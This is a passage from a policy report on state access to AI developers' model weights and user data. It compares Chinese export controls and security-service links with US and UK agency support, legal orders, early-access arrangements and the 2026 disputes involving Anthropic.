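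| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on users' own devices | Outside the export controls |
| Installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs it on servers abroad that a foreign customer controls | Export that generally needs a licence |
| Publishes it as open source | Export with an automatic licence |

The ministry described automatic licensing as close to issuing a licence as soon as the company files.

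The draft therefore leaves most foreign business alone. This may reflect lobbying, since industry participants had reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The commerce ministry said it had consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. In its answers to reporters, the ministry did not mention the leak offence or the limits on who may fund start-ups.

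One part of the system has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register with the ministry before they export any technology on the proposed list, whether they sell ownership to a foreign buyer, license the technology for use abroad, or come under the control of a foreign owner. The requirement also covers transfers that have started but are not complete. A company in Manus's position would now have to tell the ministry about a sale to a foreign buyer, which could let officials object before the buyer sees the code. But each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, so the system depends on honest and careful reporting.

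So far, registration does not appear to have stopped open releases. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Both companies were prominent and had a record of releasing models, so their success is weak evidence of how the ministry would treat a more dangerous model or a less favoured company.

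Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and the ministry had apparently not issued a final version by early December. Webster's reading still holds for future models. For now the government favours openness, with a procedure that lets it see what is being exported. It could later withdraw the automatic licences, or adopt something like a proposal that Chinese legal experts discussed in May. Under that proposal, basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, while the most sensitive models could not be released publicly or could be offered only in China. A lab that now publishes its weights would then have to guard them permanently, and a previously adequate security budget might become much too small.

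Export controls do little to prevent theft, because thieves can ignore licensing rules, but they may reduce the risk created when a lab installs a model on a foreign customer's servers. The weights are then in a building the lab does not control, in a country whose intelligence service may be able to get in. Requiring a licence for such installations, while making it easier for the lab to use its own servers, should reduce the number of poorly guarded copies. The lab loses some contracts as a result, mainly with customers who want to keep a closed model on their own premises.

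### Why a Western lab could not buy the same controls

A Western lab with unlimited money could copy some of these measures but could not give them the force of law. It could vet investors, refuse to sell itself, keep its weights off customers' servers and forbid employees to visit certain countries. But an employee who objected could resign and fly out the next day, and the lab could only sue for breach of contract. No private company can have border guards stop a former employee, require the employee's children to seek permission for a holiday, or cancel a sale that the company's owners want.

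It makes more sense to value the Chinese controls by how much each reduces a particular risk than by what they would cost on the open market. The lab pays little for them directly, while researchers lose freedom to travel and founders get lower prices for their shares. On the evidence so far, the travel limits probably provide the most protection, mainly against recruitment abroad and the loss of training methods. Investor screening and limits on overseas copies may help a little. The Manus order and the guidance on American capital mostly stop transactions that the companies wanted.

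Western governments also restrict exports and foreign purchases, so only some of these powers are peculiar to China. Instead of exit limits, Western labs use incentives to keep researchers. High pay, interesting work and plenty of computing power reduce the number of people who leave with valuable knowledge, but companies record them as salaries and research costs rather than as security. A comparison that counts travel limits as protection for Chinese labs but ignores this spending would understate how well Western labs are protected.

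## How to judge whether the state has used its access

Chinese law lets security officers ask an AI developer for its weights, data and help. American officials and legislators have gone further and accused particular developers, mainly DeepSeek and Zhipu, of already working with China's military or intelligence services. Some of these accusations come with documents, while others depend on one unnamed person. An analyst can place each claim on a ladder according to how much its authors have shown:

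| Rung | What it takes | Claims that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A law that lets the state ask | The duties to assist intelligence work and to let officers obtain data |
| Institutional channel | A body or relationship through which requests or information could pass | Party organisations, state shareholders, military purchasing, security certification of chips |
| Official allegation | A government or legislature asserts that something happened without publishing proof | DeepSeek's "willing" support for military and intelligence work; its sharing of user data with surveillance bodies; a military cyber unit's visits to Zhipu |
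| Documented cooperation | A contract, report or admission showing that a developer worked for a security body | In part, research by four Zhipu founders that an institute linked to the MSS helped fund |
| Proven transfer | Records, forensic evidence or an admission that weights or data reached a security body | None publicly known |

Only better evidence strengthens a claim, however serious the accusation or however many outlets repeat it. If an official accuses a lab of handing over data, the claim remains an allegation until somebody produces a record of the transfer. Evidence also applies only to the company, asset and state body it concerns. Proof that the army runs a DeepSeek model would not show that the MSS has Alibaba's chat logs.

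### Channels other than a formal demand

An officer may not need a written demand if the state already has someone inside the lab or a contract with it.

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company with at least three full Party members, and China's Company Law requires the company to support its activities. Almost any sizeable Chinese lab probably qualifies, so the existence of a Party branch doesn't help an analyst tell one lab from another. A Party secretary who is also a senior manager could hear about an unreleased model in an ordinary meeting and pass on a request without citing a law. But no public evidence shows a Party organisation at an AI developer doing this, and much of a branch's routine work consists of study sessions and recruitment.

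Fewer companies have state shareholders. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. ByteDance is a well-known example: a state-backed investor bought 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and received a board seat. A director sees plans and budgets, which may reveal when a new model is due, but has no ordinary reason to receive the model's weights. By contrast, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled it through his own companies, at least in early 2025.

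Subsidised computing could give the state closer access than a small shareholding. If a state-owned company runs the servers where a lab trains its models, that company's staff control the machines that hold the weights. An analyst would need to know who operates the data centre and whether the lab encrypts what it stores there.

Military purchasing involves models from at least five developers. The two House committees collected notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, that mention Chinese models by name. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the committees' work, describes five of them:

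| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network that staff could adapt for local use | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen |
| May 2026 | Models to develop software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
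| 10 July 2026 | A model for a cyber range, where personnel practise "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | DeepSeek |

These notices are good evidence that the PLA wants to use the models but poor evidence that the developers helped, because a notice describes what a buyer wants and any contractor could download and install the published weights. According to IANS, the committees did not point to any actual operation involving DeepSeek's models.

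Military researchers have also used American models without their developers' cooperation. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that researchers had trained domestic defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Few people would conclude from this that OpenAI works for the PLA, and an analyst should be as cautious about concluding that Alibaba does because Qwen appears in a purchase notice.

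Developers also meet security bodies through work on technical standards. A Chinese safety standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, lists DeepSeek alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, apparently because both helped to draft it. The list also includes universities and a phone maker. Drafting standards gives police researchers and developers' staff a reason to talk, but it doesn't require anyone to share a model.

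### The evaluation centre and the chips

Western researchers have long described the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center as part of the MSS, and analysts often cite it as a way for the ministry to examine companies' technology. In May 2026 it and a second centre, which specialises in protecting state secrets, published their first security certifications for AI chips. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) calls both centres "state-backed", so the certifications are evidence that the state has a channel for examining companies' technology, but they do not themselves confirm the link to the MSS.

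The list covered nine chips from seven makers, according to Yicai Global's *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*. Two of the makers, Huawei and Alibaba, also develop large AI models. MLex names the others as the chip companies Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. Two other prominent chipmakers, Cambricon and Kunlunxin, were not listed. Neither account describes the centre testing a language model or receiving its weights, so the certification does not show that the centre has direct access to DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu.

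Chip certification could still affect AI labs indirectly. If evaluators find a flaw in a chip and the maker fixes it, every lab that trains on the chip becomes safer. But if the evaluators keep the flaw to themselves, they may have a way into those labs. The certificates do not show what the centre does with its findings, so they cannot be used to tell whether certification protects the labs or exposes them.

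### Research money from an institute linked to the MSS

The best-documented link between an AI developer's founders and the MSS involves a research grant. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned universities about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). According to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), MI5 said the institute funded academic research on AI and other subjects for the MSS, and that more than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to its projects.

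Three weeks later, Bloomberg connected the institute to Zhipu through a 78-page project report. The report named four of the company's co-founders as participants, including chief executive Zhang Peng, according to EconoTimes' *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (2026). The project ran from January 2018 to December 2021 on an approved budget of 2.94 million yuan, or about $430,000. CGTRI shared the cost with China's main public funder of basic science. The researchers proposed AI systems to search social media posts for emerging events and reveal links between people. Such systems would be useful to a security service.

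The project report is evidence that the founders took part, but the connection to the MSS depends on MI5's claim. The founders may not have known of it. MI5 said that some of the UK-linked researchers might not even have known that CGTRI was involved. Bloomberg described capabilities that the project proposed, but had no evidence that anyone had deployed the tools. The work also began before the founders started Zhipu in 2019 and did not concern the company's model weights.

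Zhipu and the four founders did not respond to Bloomberg. China rejected MI5's alert, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’: China rejects MI5 espionage alert*. The case belongs partway up the ladder, because documents support the cooperation but only an allegation identifies the security body behind it.

### What a US official told Reuters about DeepSeek

According to the Taipei Times (2025), a senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" help to the Chinese military and to intelligence operations, and would probably go on doing so. The official also accused the company of sharing user data with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

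DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in PLA procurement records, according to *US official* (2025), a summary by the Hong Kong broadcaster TVB News. This count was the main public support for the first accusation, but Reuters could not independently verify the records. Even if the count is right, it may mean only that many military offices wanted a free and capable model.

The official anticipated this objection and told Reuters that DeepSeek's effort "goes above and beyond open-source access". This is the most important part of the claim because it would mean that DeepSeek had given the PLA something it could not download, such as help from engineers, an adapted model or a model that had not yet been released. But the procurement count does not distinguish that kind of help from ordinary use of published weights. The official may have had intelligence that does, since governments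 often withhold evidence to protect their sources, but outsiders cannot check it.

The accusation about user data is more serious because it describes a transfer to the state. Proving it would require evidence that a security body received particular records from DeepSeek. The company did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices. The official's government was trying to limit DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, which is a reason to want corroboration but not to dismiss the claim.

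On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products, including other companies' products built on its models, and to remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The public notice appeared on 20 October and referred to a recommendation by a federal council and "affiliated evidence". The ban does not confirm what the official told Reuters, because officials could have judged the products too risky from Chinese law and DeepSeek's handling of data alone. China's foreign ministry objected that Washington was politicising technology and trade in the name of national security, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026).

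American officials have made less specific claims about larger companies. The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) welcomed that decision and cited press reports that a senior Pentagon official wanted to add Alibaba and Baidu. A listing can seriously hurt a company's business, but it does not by itself show that the company gave the military a model.

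### The two congressional investigations

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security and accused it of sending Americans' data to China. The committee had solid evidence for part of this. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that the company stored user data in China, and outside security researchers had found code in its web login page that connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. The committee acknowledged that nobody had confirmed how much data passed through that connection.

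Storing data in China makes it easier for the state to obtain, because Chinese officers can then use the Data Security Law to ask for it. The committee did not identify an officer who had done so. It argued that, because DeepSeek was not transparent, people had to assume its outputs served Beijing's interests. That may be a sensible rule for a government deciding which apps to ban, but it can't show whether the state has obtained any data, because it would lead to the same conclusion about any Chinese company.

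The committee also listed DeepSeek's connections to the Chinese state. The company operated in a subsidised technology district in Hangzhou, Liang had studied under an academic whose research included drone swarms, and DeepSeek had ties to a state-backed laboratory in Zhejiang. These connections might help an officer get an introduction, but many successful Chinese technology companies could have similar ones.

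The committee's public case on user data relied on company documents, technical tests and Chinese law, so outsiders can check most of it. China's foreign ministry had already responded to the general charge in February 2025, saying that the government had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally. That denial does not cover demands that Chinese law allows.

The second investigation led to a more specific allegation. On 20 November 2026 the same committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They alleged in an annex that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic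 warfare.

The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu. American intelligence agencies normally use that phrase for information that is credible and plausible but not well corroborated, though congressional committees need not follow the same standard. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, as IANS noted. The bureau might have wanted an unreleased Zhipu model, a price quote, or technical support for GLM models that another contractor had installed. The October 2024 purchase notice makes an ordinary customer relationship plausible.

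If the visits took place, they would show that Zhipu had a channel to military intelligence, one of the three groups of agencies that can use the National Intelligence Law. They would not show that it had a channel to the MSS or that it handed anything over.

The public annexes on Zhipu and on state support for AI developers together fill about two pages, and a classified annex follows them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees also drew on hearings and classified briefings, so the basis for the Zhipu allegation may be in material the public cannot see. The company documents the committees collected would not help much, because they came from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. Those companies could explain how they used Chinese models but had no obvious way of knowing who visited Zhipu.

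The annex on state support concerns influence more than access. A developer that depends on state funds will find it harder to refuse a request, so there is good reason to ask who pays for its computing. But a government may also subsidise AI companies to help them grow. The chairmen themselves wrote that China's cabinet had ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", an aim that favours publishing models over keeping them for the security services.

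Both chairmen are Republicans who want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so they had reason to present the evidence strongly. Their caution about the visits therefore makes the allegation somewhat more credible. IANS published no reply from Zhipu or Beijing.

### No public case of the state taking unreleased weights

There is no known public case of the MSS or one of its bureaus taking unreleased weights from a Chinese AI developer. Nor has anyone published proof that a developer gave a security body its users' conversations. US agencies have alleged that the Chinese government knew of distillation campaigns against American models, but it could have known of them without receiving the results.

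Unlike most reported contacts, the commerce ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in mid-2026 covered some unreleased models. Officials may have learned about the companies' plans, but none of the unnamed sources in the account carried by The Straits Times described a lab handing over a copy of a model.

This lack of cases is weak evidence that the state has left the labs alone. Secrecy rules on intelligence work would stop a lab or its employees from revealing a request, and a lawsuit is unlikely to expose one. Foreign intelligence agencies that found out might also stay quiet to protect an informant or their access to a hacked network.

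A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the silence should change an analyst's mind. Suppose the analyst starts with a 50% belief that officers have copied a particular lab's unreleased weights, and thinks that such an event would have a 10% chance of becoming public. If nothing becomes public, the belief should fall only to about 47%:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

The lack of public reports would be stronger evidence that the state hasn't used its access if such use were more likely to be exposed. With a 60% chance of exposure, a 50% belief that the state had used its access would fall to about 29%. But a lack of reports can't raise the estimate, so it's a mistake to treat secrecy as a sign that the state must have used its access.

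Some kinds of access are also easier to discover than others. The Yahoo case became known because the Chinese court cited the company's information when it convicted the journalist Shi Tao. If police use a chatbot's logs to prosecute someone, the verdict may reveal the source of the logs. An intelligence bureau that copies a model for its own analysts has no similar need to mention the copying. The public record therefore probably understates transfers of model weights even more than transfers of user data.

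Better evidence could still appear. A former employee might publish a signed request, or a leaked contract might show that a lab had to deliver an unreleased model. A military paper might report results from a version the developer had never released. Such a paper would be strong evidence that somebody had supplied or stolen the weights, but investigators would still have to establish which.

### Cooperation, purchase and compulsion

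The word "willingly" in the official's statement to Reuters matters because what a developer can do about state access depends on how the state obtains it. The statement describes voluntary help, so it doesn't support the claim that Beijing forces companies to help, although people often cite it alongside the National Intelligence Law for that purpose. If the official was right, DeepSeek's conduct shows very little about how another lab would respond to an unwelcome demand.

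| How the state gets access | What it might receive | What the lab's own security can do |
|---|---|---|
| Willing cooperation | Early models, training methods and engineers' continuing help | Very little, because managers approve the access |
| Purchase | Whatever the contract specifies | Limit the delivery to one version, or to use through the lab's servers |
| Compulsion | What officers know to ask for and the lab still holds | Reduce what exists to hand over, for example by deleting old chat logs |

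A lab that fears compulsion can store fewer conversations and encrypt files so that customers hold the keys, though officials may object. Reluctant engineers might also do only what a request requires, while willing ones would give the bureau much more. Willing cooperation should therefore lower an analyst's trust in a lab more than a single forced handover of a file.

Purchase is the most ordinary of the three, since governments everywhere buy software. A contract leaves records, may name the version supplied and gives the lab some say over the terms. The main danger is that the sale creates another copy of the model. If a lab installs an unreleased model on a military network, the lab's own controls no longer protect that copy, and a foreign agency can try to steal it there. The PLA may guard that network better than the lab guards its offices, but the lab cannot verify this.

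In practice the three can be hard to separate. A founder who needs a licence or permission to travel may offer help before anyone asks, and a bureau may pay for help that a lab felt unable to refuse. An analyst who knows only that a lab helped should not guess at its motives.

When a company publishes its model's weights, the state has less to demand from it. As Webster points out, anyone with enough computing power can use an open-weight model as they like, so the MSS can run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on its own machines without telling the company. It would need DeepSeek only for unpublished material, such as its next model or its chatbot's logs, and for help from its engineers.

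The same fact can therefore mean different things for different developers. If a military unit used V4-Pro, an analyst would learn almost nothing about DeepSeek's relations with the state. If the unit ran a private copy of Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, whose weights are not public, somebody must have sold, given or stolen that copy.

Open weights also let a foreign customer keep its data away from the developer. Airbnb told the House committees that it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support. If Alibaba never received those customers' messages, the Chinese state could not obtain them by ordering Alibaba in Hangzhou to hand them over. When people type into a chatbot on a Chinese company's servers, the state's access to their messages depends on what the company stores and how it responds to the state's demands.

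## What Western governments supply to AI developers and demand from them

American officials can obtain some of what people type into ChatGPT or Claude, and American agencies help the companies behind those chatbots keep foreign spies out. British agencies do both on a smaller scale. More of this is public than in China, because companies sometimes sue and courts publish many of their rulings. But several of the most important American demands of 2026 were informal requests, and the evidence for them again comes largely from unnamed sources.

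### What the agencies offer

| Body | What it can do for an AI developer | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigate spies, hackers and thieving employees; warn likely victims | Investigation, shared intelligence, occasional active defence |
| National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency | Publish guidance; share threat intelligence with defence contractors | Advice, shared intelligence |
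| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency | Publish warnings; scan the internet-facing systems of eligible organisations that sign up | Advice, testing |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department | Test models for dangerous abilities and security flaws | Testing |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Publish guidance; send alerts; help after serious attacks | Advice, shared intelligence |
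| UK National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5 | Advise on insiders, investors and buildings | Advice |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and their safeguards | Testing |

With a warrant, FBI agents can search a suspect's home and read their messages, which is the help a lab would find hardest to buy. They investigated the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, but he had already copied the files before they began. The case therefore helps other labs mainly by deterring theft.

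The FBI sometimes removes an attacker's tools from private computers. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that agents with court warrants had deleted malware from more than 4,000 American computers. Hackers working for China had planted it. The deletion was active defence, but no public account describes American agencies doing the same for an AI developer.

CAISI's testing has led to at least one security fix. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the centre's staff had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a computer for its user, and that the company repaired them within one business day. Those flaws endangered users rather than the company's weights. CAISI's tests more often measure what a model can do, which helps a government decide how dangerous the model is but doesn't make it harder to steal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes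 a July 2026 assessment in which CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute compared the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with that of leading American models. In 41 attempts at known flaws, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target software, while the best closed models succeeded on about 20.

The NSA offers defence contractors free threat intelligence and a filter for malicious web addresses. Several leading labs have had Pentagon contracts and may qualify, but it is not publicly known which of them use the service. Britain mostly offers advice. In a September 2026 alert, for example, MI5 warned universities about a Chinese research funder and left them to check their own projects.

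None of this amounts to the government support that Gekker and colleagues think a lab would need to withstand the most capable states. The labs still "secure and police themselves", as VandeHei (2026) wrote in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

The most detailed public example of American agencies helping AI developers is an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (8 September 2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024.

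The agencies told the labs how the traffic reached them. Some came through ordinary accounts, and some through cloud companies or resellers whose systems strip out details that identify the customer. Chinese developers also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a lab blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an article on the cybersecurity news site SecureWorld.

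This is useful to a lab because it normally sees only its own traffic. Anthropic can't tell from its logs that a customer it has just banned is also sending the same questions to Gemini. It is less clear how much the agencies added to what the labs already knew. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each reported distillation in February, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site. Anthropic had already counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In an April memo, the White House promised to share intelligence about such campaigns with the companies, The Next Web reported. The advisory came more than four months later, and some of its contents may have come from the labs themselves.

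The agencies asked the labs to do three things, all at their own expense:

1. Detect suspicious accounts, for example new ones that immediately use as much as their subscription allows.
2. Subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
3. Share intelligence with other labs, cloud companies and resellers.

The second request could take up engineers' time and drive away a lab's customers. SecureWorld explains that the agencies want labs to weaken answers without telling the account holder, since a distiller who knew would switch routes. But a bank that sends Claude a million similar documents may look much like a distiller. If the lab mistakes it for one, the bank gets worse answers without knowing why.

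SecureWorld points out that, for the third request, the agencies did not specify who would bring the companies together or what legal protection they would have for sharing information with competitors. The April memo had included a promise to help the private sector coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. When the advisory came out, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged AI companies to "take immediate steps to safeguard their platforms", as quoted in AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*.

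The advisory therefore counts as advice and shared intelligence. It is the American counterpart of the MSS's June warning about relay services, which addressed the same grey market from the Chinese side. The advisory is more detailed than the Chinese notice but does little to protect model weights, because a distiller copies a model's behaviour without breaking into the servers that hold the weights.

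Congress may also protect labs through sanctions, which no lab could buy. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence for this in the advisory. China's embassy had called the similar accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Some of the advisory's dates are also odd. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, while DeepSeek had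 first released both R1 and V3 by January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind, but a lab that searched its logs for the stated period would be searching the wrong months.

### Which legal orders could reach weights

If an American agency wanted the weights of an unreleased model, as the Chinese officer in the earlier example did, the powers that critics of Western surveillance cite most often would be poorly suited to getting them.

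| Power | Could it reach users' conversations? | Could it reach unreleased weights? |
|---|---|---|
| US Section 702 directive | Yes, those of targeted foreigners abroad | Very unlikely |
| US national security letter | No, only details that identify a user | No |
| US warrant, extended abroad by the CLOUD Act | Yes | Possibly, as evidence of a crime |
| UK technical capability notice | Only by making a later warrant workable | No |
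| UK equipment interference warrant | Yes | Plausibly |

The April 2024 version of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order communications providers to help collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States. Each year a special court approves the rules for choosing targets, but not the individual targets. This version covers many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, probably including chatbot companies. Congress set it to expire in April 2026, so the current terms may differ. Section 702 is a poor match for model weights, because they are not a foreigner's messages and an American lab is not a foreigner abroad.

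A national security letter is a written demand that a senior FBI official can sign without a judge's approval. It can require a communications company to disclose a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the content of messages.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid warrant must produce data it controls even if the server is in another country, such as Ireland. A judge must still find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime. If a lab keeps its model weights on rented servers, the government might be able to obtain them through a warrant addressed to the cloud company, without the lab's help. It could seek such a warrant to investigate stolen code, but not simply to get a good model for an agency's analysts.

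An American court has already forced a company to hand over a valuable secret file of its own. In 2013 the FBI was pursuing one user of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, and obtained an order for the keys that protected all of its users' traffic. The owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, and the court fined him $5,000 a day. He gave up the keys and closed the company. Encryption keys resemble model weights in that whoever copies them no longer needs the company's cooperation. But the government needed the keys for a court-approved investigation, and it would need a comparable reason to demand a model's weights.

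The Defense Production Act may come closer. It lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts. It is unclear whether this power would cover a model that the lab does not sell.

In Britain, a technical capability notice requires a telecoms operator to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, which can include removing encryption that the operator applied. The notice does not itself obtain any data. The British power best suited to obtaining model weights is the equipment interference warrant, which authorises state hacking. Intelligence agencies can use it to obtain any kind of information from a device, so it could in principle reach weights kept on servers in London. A minister must find the warrant necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must normally approve it.

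### Early access to models

In 2026 the US government relied more on export controls, contracts and requests than on surveillance law. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their models before wider release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client summary from the law firm Skadden).

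A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", a category based on classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the NSA makes the final decision, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists the conditions, including confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders on the government's side.

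An agency can have access to a model without holding a copy of its weights. In the July test of Kimi K3, the government's testers ran American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot do this, but it does not necessarily require a copy. If an agency did hold a copy, the lab would depend on the agency's security, which can fail. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA.

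The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* warned that taking part might become almost compulsory anyway, because a developer that stayed out could attract national security scrutiny. VandeHei has since reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but named neither the models nor his sources.

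### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department also used a compulsory power, directing Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The models became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis published by Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

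The directive required Anthropic to withhold its models rather than give them to the state. It still shows how much control a Western government can exercise over a private developer within a day. It was stricter in one respect than China's October draft, which does not apply export controls to foreigners' use of a model through an app or website.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Another dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude it from contracts.

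Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

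The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning could affect other labs, because a developer that keeps control of its model to prevent misuse may look to a military customer like a supplier that could interfere with an operation.

### The pause in cryptography research

The request that most resembles informal pressure in China concerns research into breaking encryption. VandeHei reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked the companies to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

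Two unnamed people told Reuters that all three companies had complied, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said that Google's research stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei, however, wrote that it was unclear whether all the labs had paused.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement that neither announced nor denied a pause. The companies said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet, reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making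 similar discoveries. This looks like a polite objection to the NSA's request, though the companies did not mention it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more supportive. He said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

The NSA was considering further measures, according to Geo News, including security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a right for the agency to see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would become formal rules. Clearances would give labs some protection, since government investigators would vet their staff. But they could exclude foreign researchers American labs rely on, and one source said some of them might lose access to their own work.

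Seeing the results first would give the NSA the same advantage that the MSS gets from China's vulnerability reports. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could use a weakness against foreign targets before anyone fixed it. In this case, though, American agencies warned the public on 2 December and told organisations to change their encryption.

### How the legal checks compare

| | China | United States | United Kingdom |
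|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a demand? | Officials; the law requires no court | A judge for warrants; a court for the yearly rules under Section 702; officials for national security letters, export controls and requests | Usually a minister and a judicial commissioner |
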